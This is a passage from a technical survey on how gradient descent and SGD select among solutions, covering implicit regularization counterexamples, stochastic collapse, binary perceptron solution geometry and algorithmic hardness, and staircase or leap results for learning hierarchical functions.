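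The example also poses a simpler problem for Bayesian accounts. The weights that fit are the same for every γ above zero. The first two must be 5 and −1, and the third must be at most 1. With any prior that doesn't depend on the data, the noiseless posterior is therefore the same for γ = 1, 2 and 5. Training gives three different functions because its result depends on the errors during training as well as on which weights fit.

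The size of the effect is another matter. At γ = 5 the trained weight vector is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest one. Vardi and Shamir also prove that, when training from zero reaches a perfect fit, the ℓ2 norm of a ReLU neuron is never more than twice the minimum. The argument is short: gradient flow never moves away from the minimum-norm solution, so it ends no further from that solution than it started, and the triangle inequality does the rest. For strictly increasing activations such as Leaky ReLU, the ℓ2 norm is exactly right. An approximate regularizer therefore remains possible, as does one that depends on the data, although the second option needs some restriction. (One can always define R to be 0 at whatever training returns and 1 elsewhere.)

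They extend the result to a neuron with a trainable output weight v. For this neuron, the only bias that a function of the weights can express is balance, meaning that v and the incoming weight vector have equal size. The extension depends on an assumption about where training converges, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, asked whether such examples are typical. For one or two ReLU neurons and random inputs of sufficiently high dimension with equal variance in every direction, they prove that gradient descent ends at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm solution, where n is the number of examples and d the dimension. They call the two solutions very close but not identical. The distance shrinks as d grows, but so does the length of the minimum-norm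 solution, and at the same rate if the labels keep their size. When a fixed share of the labels is negative, the distance does not vanish relative to that length. The theorem also assumes that the neuron initially responds to every training example, because a neuron that starts out inactive on an example with a positive label can stay inactive on it.

### Convex problems

Similar failures occur without the awkward loss surfaces of networks. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, found them in stochastic convex optimization, where the learner receives random convex functions and tries to minimize their average. SGD provably generalizes in this setting, with an excess error of order 1/√T after T examples, so the only question is whether a regularizer explains why.

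Dauber and colleagues start with a bowl-shaped function whose flat bottom is the half-line of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0. The bowl's sides are skewed, so gradient descent from (0, 0) drifts to the right as it approaches the line. With very small steps it ends at about (0.19, 1), although (0, 1) is nearer. With a symmetric bowl it would end at (0, 1). Both points minimize both functions, so a regularizer that explains both results must have the same value at each point. A strongly convex regularizer, such as the squared ℓ2 norm, would then have a lower value at some point between them, which also minimizes both functions, so it can't explain both results. By varying the shape of the bowl, Dauber and colleagues exclude every fixed regularizer that satisfies mild conditions (essentially, it is not constant and a penalized point has penalized neighbours). For each one there is a convex problem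 where some other point has a training loss no higher than that of SGD's solution and a strictly lower regularizer value.

A regularizer chosen separately for each data distribution is harder to rule out. Dauber and colleagues give a distribution for which no strongly convex regularizer works when the dimension is at least comparable to the number of examples. Different random samples send SGD to distant points with equal training loss, and a strongly convex function can't favour all of them. Their result for arbitrary regularizers is weaker, because some regularizer always describes SGD in a trivial sense. But on one of their distributions, the set of points that match or beat SGD on both training loss and the regularizer is so large that an arbitrary choice from it could overfit some other convex problem. Explaining why SGD generalizes would then require further facts about the particular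 problem. This last result fails in low dimensions, where staying within a ball of fixed size ensures generalization once there are enough examples. All of these problems were constructed for the proofs, so they show that a universal regularizer is impossible, but they don't show how well one might work for ordinary networks.

### Gradient noise and sets of zero volume

SGD can also be drawn to weights that a sampler would never return exactly. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever the learning rate or batch size. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every example gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, they stay at zero for any activation function that passes through the origin. These sets require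 exact equalities, so they have zero volume, and a prior with a density gives them probability zero.

These sets matter if SGD approaches them from outside. Near them, the gradient noise shrinks in proportion to the distance, so it multiplies the distance by a random factor instead of adding a random amount. Take a number that each step multiplies by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its average grows by 5% per step, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so after a hundred steps it has typically fallen to about half a percent of its starting value. In continuous time, a weight with growth rate μ and noise strength ζ shrinks to zero when μ < ζ²/2. Chen and colleagues analyze a loss with two minima and a local maximum between them at zero. With enough noise of this kind, the weight ends up at the maximum. Noise of constant strength, which the standard Langevin method uses to sample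 from a posterior, would keep pushing it away.

They then trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, while batch size had no such simple effect. Networks with nearly identical neurons occupy a positive but very small volume of weight space. If two neurons have 100 independent Gaussian weights each, the prior probability that they differ by less than a tenth of their length is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Conditioning on the training data could raise this probability.

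Noise may be only part of the cause of the clusters. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) finds that when the noise is equally strong in k directions leading away from the set, noise alone can trap the weights only if k is below 2. A pair of neurons can differ in hundreds of directions, so unless the noise is very uneven, an inward pull from the loss or from weight decay would have to help trap them. Slow separation can also be mistaken for attraction. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) shows that two similar neurons move apart only when SGD samples inputs on which they respond differently, and such inputs may be rare.

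Collapse need not change the function. Two identical neurons with outgoing weight v compute the same function as one neuron with outgoing weight 2v and another with outgoing weight zero, which are not identical. Many nearby networks also give the same labels on any finite test set, so a sampler could return the same labels without drawing a collapsed network. The function does change when the collapsed part would otherwise have learned something. In a two-layer linear network with noisy targets, Chen and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, SGD never learns a component of the data whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate, although noiseless gradient descent would. Ignoring weak components helps generalization when they are mostly noise.

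A network that is missing such a component doesn't fit its training data exactly, so it lies outside the noiseless posterior. A comparison is fair only after the learning rate has dropped and the components that can recover have recovered. In the image classifiers, a longer period at the high learning rate led to fewer independent neurons and to better test accuracy after the drop, even though training loss had levelled off long before. That fits the theory, but longer training may have changed other things as well.

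### Rank, volume and other summaries

Razin and Cohen suggest using rank instead of a norm to describe the bias. They tested the idea on tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices, and found that gradient descent from small initial values recovered rank-one tensors with three or four indices, each taking eight values. Factorizing a tensor corresponds to training a certain kind of nonlinear network, so the tendency isn't confined to linear models. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (Wang and Chou, 2026) reports that the low-rank phase of training persists when the target matrix contains small errors. But training in that paper uses every entry of the target, so if the target has full rank, low rank describes only an intermediate stage of training.

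Rank describes the bias of training less well for ReLU networks. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) prove that gradient flow can fail to minimize the ranks of the weight matrices, even approximately, for most datasets of two examples. They also prove that sufficiently deep ReLU networks are biased towards low rank in several settings. Rank can't distinguish between the candidate solutions for Vardi and Shamir's single neuron, because they all have rank one.

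Other functions can describe the biases of particular algorithms. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) studies gradient descent whose step length does not depend on the size of the gradient. It shows that, with suitably decreasing steps, this method almost surely converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) on the loss (xy − 1)². Of the infinitely many solutions, these two are both the flattest and the closest to the origin. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) fits an explicit regularizer to the behaviour of practical networks, treating the trained weights as if they minimized the loss plus an unknown penalty. Vardi and Shamir's result implies that such a penalty can't be exact for every dataset, but it could still be a useful approximation.

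Volume could also give a Bayesian explanation for such biases. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) found a strong bias towards rank one in 20 by 20 completion problems and proposed that volume might account for it. *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (Chen, Kotwal and Menon, 2025) uses an exact formula for the entropy of a matrix, which is the logarithm of the volume of the balanced factorizations that produce it. For a 2 by 2 matrix and two layers, this volume is proportional to the square root of the nuclear norm. It therefore grows with |w| in Razin and Cohen's problem, where training can also increase |w|. But the volume grows only by a factor of 2.3 between w = 0 and w = 10, while a standard Gaussian prior on the factors lowers the density by a factor of about 3,600. Whether Bayesian sampling favours the large entry depends on how heavily the prior penalizes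 large weights.

Volume need not favour low rank either. Chen, Kotwal and Menon prove that when the loss is a symmetric function of the singular values, adding the entropy term makes all the singular values equal. This result doesn't cover matrix sensing, where they note that there is still no method for identifying where gradient flow ends, even for 2 by 2 matrices.

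## Proofs that efficient algorithms reach only rare solutions of the binary perceptron

Volumes are easier to compare when the weights are discrete, because then one only has to count. The standard example is the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose n weights are each 1 or −1. It labels an input by the sign of the weighted sum. To fit m training examples, a weight vector σ must satisfy

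⟨g_a, σ⟩ ≥ κ√n for a = 1, …, m

where g_a is the a-th input multiplied by its label, and the margin κ (often zero) sets how much slack each example needs. Most theorems assume random inputs and random labels, so the g_a are simply m random vectors. The number of constraints grows in proportion to n, and the ratio α = m/n is the constraint density. A symmetric version of the model requires |⟨g_a, σ⟩| ≤ κ√n instead. It is less natural as a classifier, but proofs are easier because −σ is a solution whenever σ is. The Hamming distance between two weight vectors is the number of weights on which they differ.

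Each of the 2ⁿ weight vectors computes a different function of real-valued inputs. Under a uniform prior over the weight vectors, each function has prior mass 2⁻ⁿ and the posterior is uniform over the solutions. This prior has no bias towards simple functions, so if an algorithm returns some solutions more often than others, that bias comes from the algorithm.

At zero margin, a random constraint excludes half of the weight vectors, so the average number of solutions is 2^((1−α)n). This rules out solutions above density 1. The true limit is lower, because a few training sets with very many solutions inflate the average. The physicists Krauth and Mézard predicted a limit of about 0.833 in 1989, and a long series of proofs has now confirmed it. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) puts the limit between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The limit for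 the symmetric version is −log 2 / log P(|Z| ≤ κ), where Z is a standard normal variable, or about 1.82 when κ = 1.

### Why almost every solution is isolated

Gong and Li (2026) prove in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that a typical solution has no other solution near it. At every positive density, there are constants c and δ such that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√n), all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within Hamming distance δn. They call this strong freezing. Physicists had predicted it long before, but earlier proofs covered only symmetric models. The new theorem holds for both versions of the perceptron at every margin, and for any random inputs whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one.

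A typical solution is isolated because some of its constraints are nearly tight. The sums ⟨g_a, σ⟩ are spread over a range of order √n, and flipping one weight changes each of them by an amount of order one. Roughly √n of the αn constraints are therefore close enough to their threshold for a single flip to violate them. The chance that a flip violates none of them is e^(−constant × √n), and there are only n flips to try. Flipping k weights shifts the sums by about √k, which could violate about √(kn) constraints. As long as k/n is small, the number of ways to choose k weights grows too slowly to offset the smaller chance that all the constraints still hold.

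The calculation is exact when the labels come from a teacher, another binary perceptron with random weights. With 10,000 weights and 3,000 random Gaussian inputs, a student that differs from the teacher in one weight disagrees with it on about 0.64% of inputs, so it matches all 3,000 labels with probability 5 × 10⁻⁹. There are 10,000 such students, so the expected number that match every label is 0.00005. The same result applies to posterior samples, because the teacher is one. Every weight vector was equally likely to be the teacher before the data, and every one that fits the data is still equally likely afterwards. The isolation is short-range, though. The expected number of other solutions six flips away is about five, so at this density "a distance proportional to n" means about 0.05% of the weights.

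Random labels are harder because there is no teacher to start from, and the total number of solutions, Z, is typically exponentially smaller than its average. Gong and Li avoid controlling Z by letting the number of constraints vary according to a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of constraints that exclude different sets of weight vectors independent. Suppose σ is a solution and τ is a nearby candidate. An extra constraint can only remove solutions, so it makes τ less likely to be a solution and increases σ's share of the total, 1/Z. Because these two quantities respond in opposite directions to the same independent events, a standard correlation inequality shows that they are negatively correlated. This gives an upper bound on σ's chance of having a neighbouring solution, and summing the bound over all σ cancels Z. Returning to a fixed number of constraints weakens the bound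 by a factor of only 3√m.

### Crowded regions around solutions with slack

Isolated solutions look like hopeless targets for a search, since a weight vector that is almost right gives little indication of which weights to change. Yet simple algorithms do solve the binary perceptron. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, looked for a rare class of solutions that could explain this. They defined the local entropy of a solution as

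(1/n) log (number of solutions at Hamming distance dn from it)

and weighted each solution by its number of neighbours raised to a power y, so that a large y picks out the most crowded regions. At every density below 0.833, they found solutions whose local entropy is positive at small distances. Very close to these solutions, almost every weight vector is also a solution. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but their experiments agree with it. Four heuristic algorithms could fit random labels up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75. Starting from a solution that one of them had found, a random walk that flipped one weight at a time and visited only solutions travelled a distance proportional to n.

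*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) traces the crowded regions to solutions with a large margin. At density 0.5, the largest possible margin is about 0.418. With 10,000 weights, a margin of 0.4 means that every sum ⟨g_a, σ⟩ is at least 40. Flipping ten random weights shifts a sum with a standard deviation of 6.3, so even the tightest constraint fails only if the shift exceeds six standard deviations. Nearly all of the 3 × 10³³ weight vectors within ten flips therefore fit the data.

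Each of these regions contains many solutions, but together they hold a negligible share of the total. In the symmetric model, the number of solutions is usually close to its average on a logarithmic scale. With 10,000 weights, κ = 1 and density 0.5, that average is 2^10,000 × 0.683^5,000, or about 10²¹⁸¹. A neighbourhood of 3 × 10³³ solutions is a tiny fraction of this, so the crowded regions could matter to a sampler only if there were enormously many of them. But few solutions satisfy the constraints with slack, and tightening the requirement from κ = 1 to κ = 0.9 leaves only one solution in 10¹⁶⁸. Including the neighbours of these solutions doesn't make up the difference, since strong freezing limits the share of all solutions that have any neighbour within δn.

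So a high density of solutions around one point can help a local search, but it is weak evidence of where a posterior sample will be.

*Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proves that large clusters exist, where a cluster is a set of solutions connected by steps that each change one weight. At sufficiently low density, the symmetric model has a cluster of diameter n with high probability, so one can get from some solution σ to its opposite −σ by flipping one weight at a time without violating a constraint. For any ε > 0, the original model has a cluster of diameter at least (1 − ε)n if the density is low enough. The paper also shows that, in both models, almost all solutions that satisfy a slightly stricter margin lie in clusters whose diameter is proportional to n.

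An efficient algorithm can reach the largest of these clusters at low density in about n² steps. It sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then works through the rest in blocks. For each block, it selects the constraints that most need correcting and gives each weight the sign that helps most of them. Abbe and colleagues could show only for the symmetric model that the cluster is rare. Gong and Li's theorem now implies the same for the original model, because every solution in a cluster with two or more members has a neighbour.

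### Which solutions algorithms return

That leaves open whether algorithms can sometimes find isolated solutions too. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms for which a slight change in the data changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights in the output. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842, in the limit of large n.

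The proof compares two runs of the algorithm, the second on slightly altered data. Because the algorithm is stable, the two outputs are close together. If it usually finds isolated solutions, then a small ball around the first output usually contains exactly one solution to the altered problem. Gong and colleagues divide this ball into two parts that each have a fair chance of containing a solution. A weight vector is more likely to be a solution if a nearby one is, so both parts contain a solution with probability at least 2s²/9, where s is the probability that the algorithm finds an isolated solution. The ball then contains more than one solution, so 2s²/9 can be at most 1 − s, and solving for s gives the bound.

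A second theorem in the same paper shows that if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching one, its probability of finding an isolated solution approaches zero. The limit of 0.842 alone would still allow such an algorithm to find isolated solutions 80% of the time. The second theorem covers Kim and Roche's multistage majority algorithm, on which Abbe and colleagues based theirs.

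*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) removes the constant for online algorithms, which see the training set one feature at a time. Such an algorithm sees the first feature of every example and permanently fixes the first weight before moving on to the second feature. In machine learning, "online" usually means that the examples arrive one at a time, so SGD is not in this class. At any density, every online algorithm returns an isolated solution with vanishing probability, however much computation it uses. This holds for solutions that have no other solution within slightly more than log⁴ n weight flips.

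Li and Schoenbach consider the last few weights. At most one setting of these weights can complete an isolated solution, because two completions would be too close together. The remaining features are statistically interchangeable, so a successful algorithm must be able to choose the right sign for each of them even if that feature comes next. Its last signs therefore agree with a single fixed rule applied to each feature separately, which makes their total contribution to the constraints behave like a Gaussian vector. If the completion is unique, flipping any one of these signs must violate some constraint, so the vector must lie in a thin shell next to the thresholds, where a Gaussian vector lands with vanishing probability.

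Online algorithms do find other solutions, and Jo and Lee determined the exact density up to which they can succeed. As the algorithm fixes its weights, each sum ⟨g_a, σ⟩ moves like a Brownian motion. At density α, the choice of signs can push the sums upwards with a mean-square strength of at most 2/(πα), so the push on each sum weakens as constraints are added. If E is the smallest strength that can bring every sum above its threshold by the end, the limiting density is 2/(πE). At zero margin, this limit lies between 0.32747 and 0.36664, and a deterministic algorithm succeeds with high probability at any density below the limit. Previous guarantees for polynomial-time algorithms reached only 0.005 (Kim and Roche) and 0.1 (Li, Schramm and Zhou).

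A shorter argument shows that the solutions found by Jo and Lee's own algorithm are not isolated. The algorithm's output satisfies every constraint with slack proportional to √n. Gong and colleagues show that an isolated solution must satisfy some constraint with slack of order √(log n) or less, because otherwise one could flip a weight without violating any constraint.

Beating the online limit requires a different kind of algorithm. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, characterize how well Lipschitz algorithms can perform on optimization versions of the perceptron. A Lipschitz algorithm's output changes at most in proportion to the change in the data. Li and Schoenbach expect the corresponding algorithm to work at higher densities than Jo and Lee's, but nobody has yet numerically solved the resulting equations for the binary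 perceptron.

Even algorithms designed to sample the posterior can fail to do so. *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024) proves that no stable algorithm can sample approximately uniformly from the solutions of the symmetric model, at any density where solutions exist. Most solutions have no solution nearby after a tiny change in the data, so the change moves a substantial part of the uniform distribution by a distance proportional to n, which is farther than a stable algorithm's output can move. The paper proves a similar result for Boolean circuits of limited depth. So even at low density, where some stable algorithms find solutions easily, none can sample them approximately uniformly. Guess and check samples uniformly, but at zero margin with random labels it needs at least about 2^(αn) draws.

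None of these theorems covers every polynomial-time algorithm. Isolated solutions also don't necessarily make a problem hard. Random systems of XOR equations can have frozen solutions, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly by using their algebraic structure. El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample the symmetric perceptron's solutions, but proving this would separate major complexity classes, and such a proof is a long way off.

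### Generalization with a teacher

The comparison of practical interest uses labels from a teacher perceptron, because random labels leave nothing to generalize to. In their 2015 paper, Baldassi and colleagues found that solutions from one of their heuristic algorithms had a lower test error than typical solutions, and that this error closely matched their prediction for the crowded regions. A single run of the algorithm therefore does better than a single posterior sample, but worse than the full Bayesian procedure, which averages the predictions of all the solutions.

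The comparison reverses with more data. Above a density of about 1.245, the teacher is the only solution, so guess and check would return it and make no errors. The heuristic algorithms performed poorly between densities of roughly 1 and 1.5, so just above 1.245 they fail to find the teacher even though it has all of the posterior mass.

Overparameterization can make the crowded regions easier to reach. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and binary weights in the second, trained on labels from a binary teacher. When the second layer is just wide enough for the network to fit the data, the solutions are either isolated or in separate clusters, and none of the algorithms tested could find them. At a larger width, the clusters merge into a big connected region, and algorithms succeeded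 from that width on. Isolated solutions that generalize poorly are still the overwhelming majority at this larger width, according to the same replica calculations.

### How much carries over to deep learning

The solutions in these theorems can be isolated because the weights are discrete. If a network with continuous weights classifies every example correctly with some slack, all sufficiently small changes to its weights preserve the labels, so its solutions are not isolated in the same sense. The nearest equivalent is a narrow minimum, a small region of good weights surrounded by bad ones. In the binary perceptron, an isolated solution counts as much as one in a crowded region. In a continuous space, a narrow minimum has less volume than a wide one, so narrow minima would have to be far more numerous to dominate the posterior. Narrow minima might be that numerous, but strong freezing does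 not prove that they are.

Isolation in weight space also matters less in a deep network than in the perceptron. Each perceptron function has exactly one weight vector, whereas a deep network can compute a common function with an unusual weight setting. Another difference is that real data have structure that random constraints lack.

The proofs also concern different algorithms from gradient descent, namely majority votes, online rules and general classes of stable algorithms. The stability theorems would apply to gradient descent if someone proved that its output is stable in the required sense, but Gong and colleagues verify this only for Kim and Roche's algorithm and for low-degree polynomials of the data. Gradient descent cannot directly train weights restricted to 1 and −1, so people usually train real-valued weights and use their signs in the network.

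The evidence that gradient training ends up in regions crowded with solutions is mostly numerical or heuristic. In 2021, Baldassi and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that common choices of loss function, activation function and regularization help algorithms reach these regions. They also cited a study that attributes SGD's preference for flat minima to its noise, which is stronger in directions where the loss surface is rough and weaker where it is flat. This evidence makes it plausible that gradient-trained binary networks find the same rare solutions as the heuristic algorithms, but it is much weaker than the theorems for online and stable algorithms.

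In the experiment closest to practice, the 2015 paper trained a multilayer network with binary weights on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The training method was again a heuristic rather than gradient descent. It fitted the whole training set, and a network with about ten million weights had a test error of 1.25%. A random walk through solutions, starting from the trained one, showed that the trained solution belonged to a large connected cluster. Solutions later in the walk generalized worse than the trained one. Because the walk never leaves that cluster, it can't show how the trained network compares with the posterior as a whole. That comparison requires estimates of how many weight settings reach each level of training and test error, such as density-of-states measurements on binary image classifiers.

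## Proofs that gradient descent builds complex functions from simpler parts

The binary perceptron has no hidden layer, so it cannot learn one part of a function and use it to find the rest. Networks with hidden layers can, and for them the difficulty of a function depends heavily on whether it has parts that are easy to learn first. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, illustrate this with two functions:

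h₁ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

h₂ = z₁z₂z₃z₄

Each of the d inputs is randomly 1 or −1, and the four z's are an unknown selection of these inputs. The function h₂ is a parity. The function h₁ is called a staircase because each term adds one variable to the previous term.

The two functions need similar amounts of information to identify. With 100 inputs there are about 3.9 million possible parities of four variables and 94 million possible staircases, so it takes 22 bits to specify the parity and 26 or 27 to specify the staircase. An exhaustive search would almost always identify either one from fewer than a hundred random examples. Online SGD, which uses a fresh example at every step, needs on the order of d steps for the staircase and about d³ for the parity. For d = 100 that is hundreds of steps against a million, up to constants and logarithmic factors. (Kernel methods need on the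 order of d⁴ examples for both.)

### The leap

Every function of plus-or-minus-one inputs is a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of distinct inputs. Let S₁, …, S_m be the sets of variables in the monomials whose weights are not zero. The leap of the function is

Leap(h) = min over orderings π of max over i of |S_π(i) \ (S_π(1) ∪ … ∪ S_π(i−1))|

The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one monomial introduces when the monomials are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

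The staircase h₁ has leap 1, because its terms introduce one variable at a time. The parity h₂ has leap 4, because its only monomial introduces four variables at once. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆, the best order introduces one variable, then two, then three, so the leap is 3. A long term doesn't by itself make the leap large, and a staircase with 14 steps still has leap 1.

Abbe and colleagues (2023) conjecture that online SGD on an ordinary fully connected network needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, to learn a function. Functions with a leap of 1 or 2 would then take about d steps, and each increase of 1 in the leap beyond 2 would multiply the number of steps by d.

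### How one term exposes the next

Suppose a two-layer network outputs Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), each first-layer weight starts at ±1/√d, and the output starts close to zero. The average gradient for a neuron's weight wᵢ is then proportional to the average of h(x) σ′(w · x) xᵢ.

The term z₁ gives w₁ a push of order one, so w₁ grows immediately. The term z₁z₂ gives w₂ a push equal to the average of z₁z₂ × σ′(w · x) × z₂. Since z₂² = 1, this is the average of z₁σ′(w · x), which is roughly proportional to w₁. With 100 inputs, w₁ starts at 0.1 and reaches order one once the network has learned the first term, which makes the second variable about ten times easier to detect. By the same calculation, z₁z₂z₃z₄ pushes w₄ in proportion to w₁w₂w₃, which starts at 0.001 and reaches order one by the time the network has learned the first three variables.

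With the parity alone, the average push on each weight is the product of the other three weights, and no easier term makes any of them grow first. If all four have size α, a step of size η adds about ηα³ to each on average, plus random noise of about η because the step uses only one example. After T steps the noise has accumulated to about η√T, which must stay below the weights' starting size of 1/√d or it will overwhelm the average push. That push takes about d/η steps to make the weights large. Both conditions hold when η is about 1/d² and T is about d³, which for 100 inputs means a million steps of size 0.0001.

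Ignoring constants, the weights grow as α(t) = 1/√(d − 2ηt). With d = 100, they start at 0.1 and reach only 0.14 halfway to the time when the formula diverges, then 0.32 at 90% of that time and 1 at 99%. The loss therefore stays on a plateau while the network is near a saddle point, then drops suddenly. A target with several leaps produces several plateaus. Matrix factorization from a small initialization also learns in stages, but its waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the inverse initial size, while the waiting time here grows as a power of d.

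Abbe and colleagues simulated a target with a 14-variable term,

z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄

with d = 100, on a network of 300 neurons that trained both layers together at a constant step size. The network learned z₁ in roughly d steps, the five-variable and nine-variable terms in about d³ steps each, and the 14-variable term in about d⁴. These times match leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. On its own, the last term would have leap 14, and the conjecture would put its learning time at d¹³, or 10²⁶ steps! One value of d can't establish exponents, but in other runs, on a leap-3 target with 50 to 400 inputs, the plateaus became more pronounced as d grew.

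### What the theorems cover

The first proof, in *The staircase property* by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), shows that a network can learn staircases in polynomial time, but the network has sparse random connections and quadratic activations, and is trained one neuron at a time. Their experiments used a more standard five-layer ReLU network with 30 inputs. Trained by SGD, it learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms from shortest to longest. The same network with the same settings made no progress on the ten-variable monomial alone.

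In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) study two-layer networks in the mean-field regime, where the network is very wide but its features still move. They prove that, for inputs of plus or minus one, SGD can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function has leap 1. They also prove that almost all leap-1 functions can be learned this way. The exceptions have special symmetries. In z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, for example, the three variables are interchangeable, so their weights grow together and SGD needs many more steps to tell them apart. Making the coefficients slightly unequal typically removes the problem.

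The 2023 paper proves results beyond leap 1, but for Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains the first layer before the second and projects the first-layer weights to keep them from growing too large. The theorem on first-layer training covers single monomials, and sums of nested monomials in which every leap is at least 2. The first layer finds the relevant variables in about d^(Leap − 1) steps, and if training stops much earlier, its weights have barely moved. The second layer then fits the target if it is a simple product of variables or a sum of nested products. The proof that learning happens in separate stages requires the leaps to grow as training proceeds, and it changes the step size during training to get the timing of each stage right. In the simulations, a constant step size was enough.

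The proofs for the two halves of the opening comparison therefore cover different settings. The staircase proof covers plus-or-minus-one inputs in the mean-field regime, and the d³ proof for the parity covers Gaussian inputs with layerwise training. For plus-or-minus-one inputs, the 2022 theorem shows that order d examples are not enough to learn the parity, but it doesn't show that d³ are enough. A lower bound supports the conjecture for these inputs. It shows that algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages of the target multiplied by chosen functions need about d^Leap queries, which is d⁴ for the parity. This equals d³ steps with d operations each. However, online SGD is not strictly an algorithm of this kind.

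Abbe and colleagues (2023) conjecture that the gap would narrow if training reused its examples, with d^max(Leap/2, 1) examples then being optimal. For the parity and d = 100, that means 10,000 examples instead of a million. The theory also assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows. A target with many single-variable terms and a parity over a large subset of the same variables has a leap of 1, because the parity adds no new variables, but that parity could still be very hard to fit.

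### Deeper hierarchies

Several proofs from 2026 extend this kind of learning to many layers. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an artificial grammar. A label expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s more, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m possible expansions. The network must recover the label from the final string alone.

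The network's first layer learns to predict the label from short patches of the string. Different patches that come from the same parent symbol carry the same information about the label, so the layer learns to give them nearly the same output, and the next layer can treat them as one symbol. The proof needs about m^L examples, while shallow networks are conjectured to need m^(s^L). With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, these numbers are 64 and 65,536, up to constants. The lowest level must correlate with the label before the higher layers learn anything, and this correlation plays the same role as the single-variable term in a staircase. The network's architecture must also match the grammar's tree.

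*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, by Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), studies functions whose terms can double in length at each level. With eight inputs, the first level could contain x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈, the second x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the third the product of all eight. The leap is only 2, but the function depends on every input, so the 2023 theorems don't apply. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that a network with about log₂ d layers can learn such functions in polynomial time. They also prove that networks of constant depth and polynomial width, with smooth activations and bounded weights, can't approximate them.

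*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers hierarchies that can be deeper still. For any circuit of polynomial size, layerwise SGD on a residual network can learn a hierarchy that includes the circuit's output as one of its labels. But each training example must come with the correct labels for the intermediate levels. If the circuit computes a cryptographic function, it would probably be impossible to learn from the final label alone.

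All three proofs are about networks trained one layer at a time, and Ren, Wang and Lee's uses coordinate descent, so they are better evidence of what gradient-based methods can learn than of how ordinary training behaves. It is also unclear how closely real tasks resemble the target functions in these proofs. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests that natural functions may have hierarchical structure because physical processes do, and mentions staircases as a proposed model of what deep networks learn efficiently.

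### Simplicity from saddle points

Learning in stages could also explain why networks tend to find simple functions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a common framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. In this framework, a function is simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. During training, the network moves between saddle points and learns increasingly complex solutions. In linear networks, these solutions increase in rank, as in matrix factorization.

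For deep ReLU networks, the proofs cover only the start of this process. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how gradient descent leaves the saddle at zero when the weights start small. In the optimal escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This bias is modest, since the guaranteed ratio reaches 2 only at layer 16. They suggest that training then visits further saddles, but they don't prove it.

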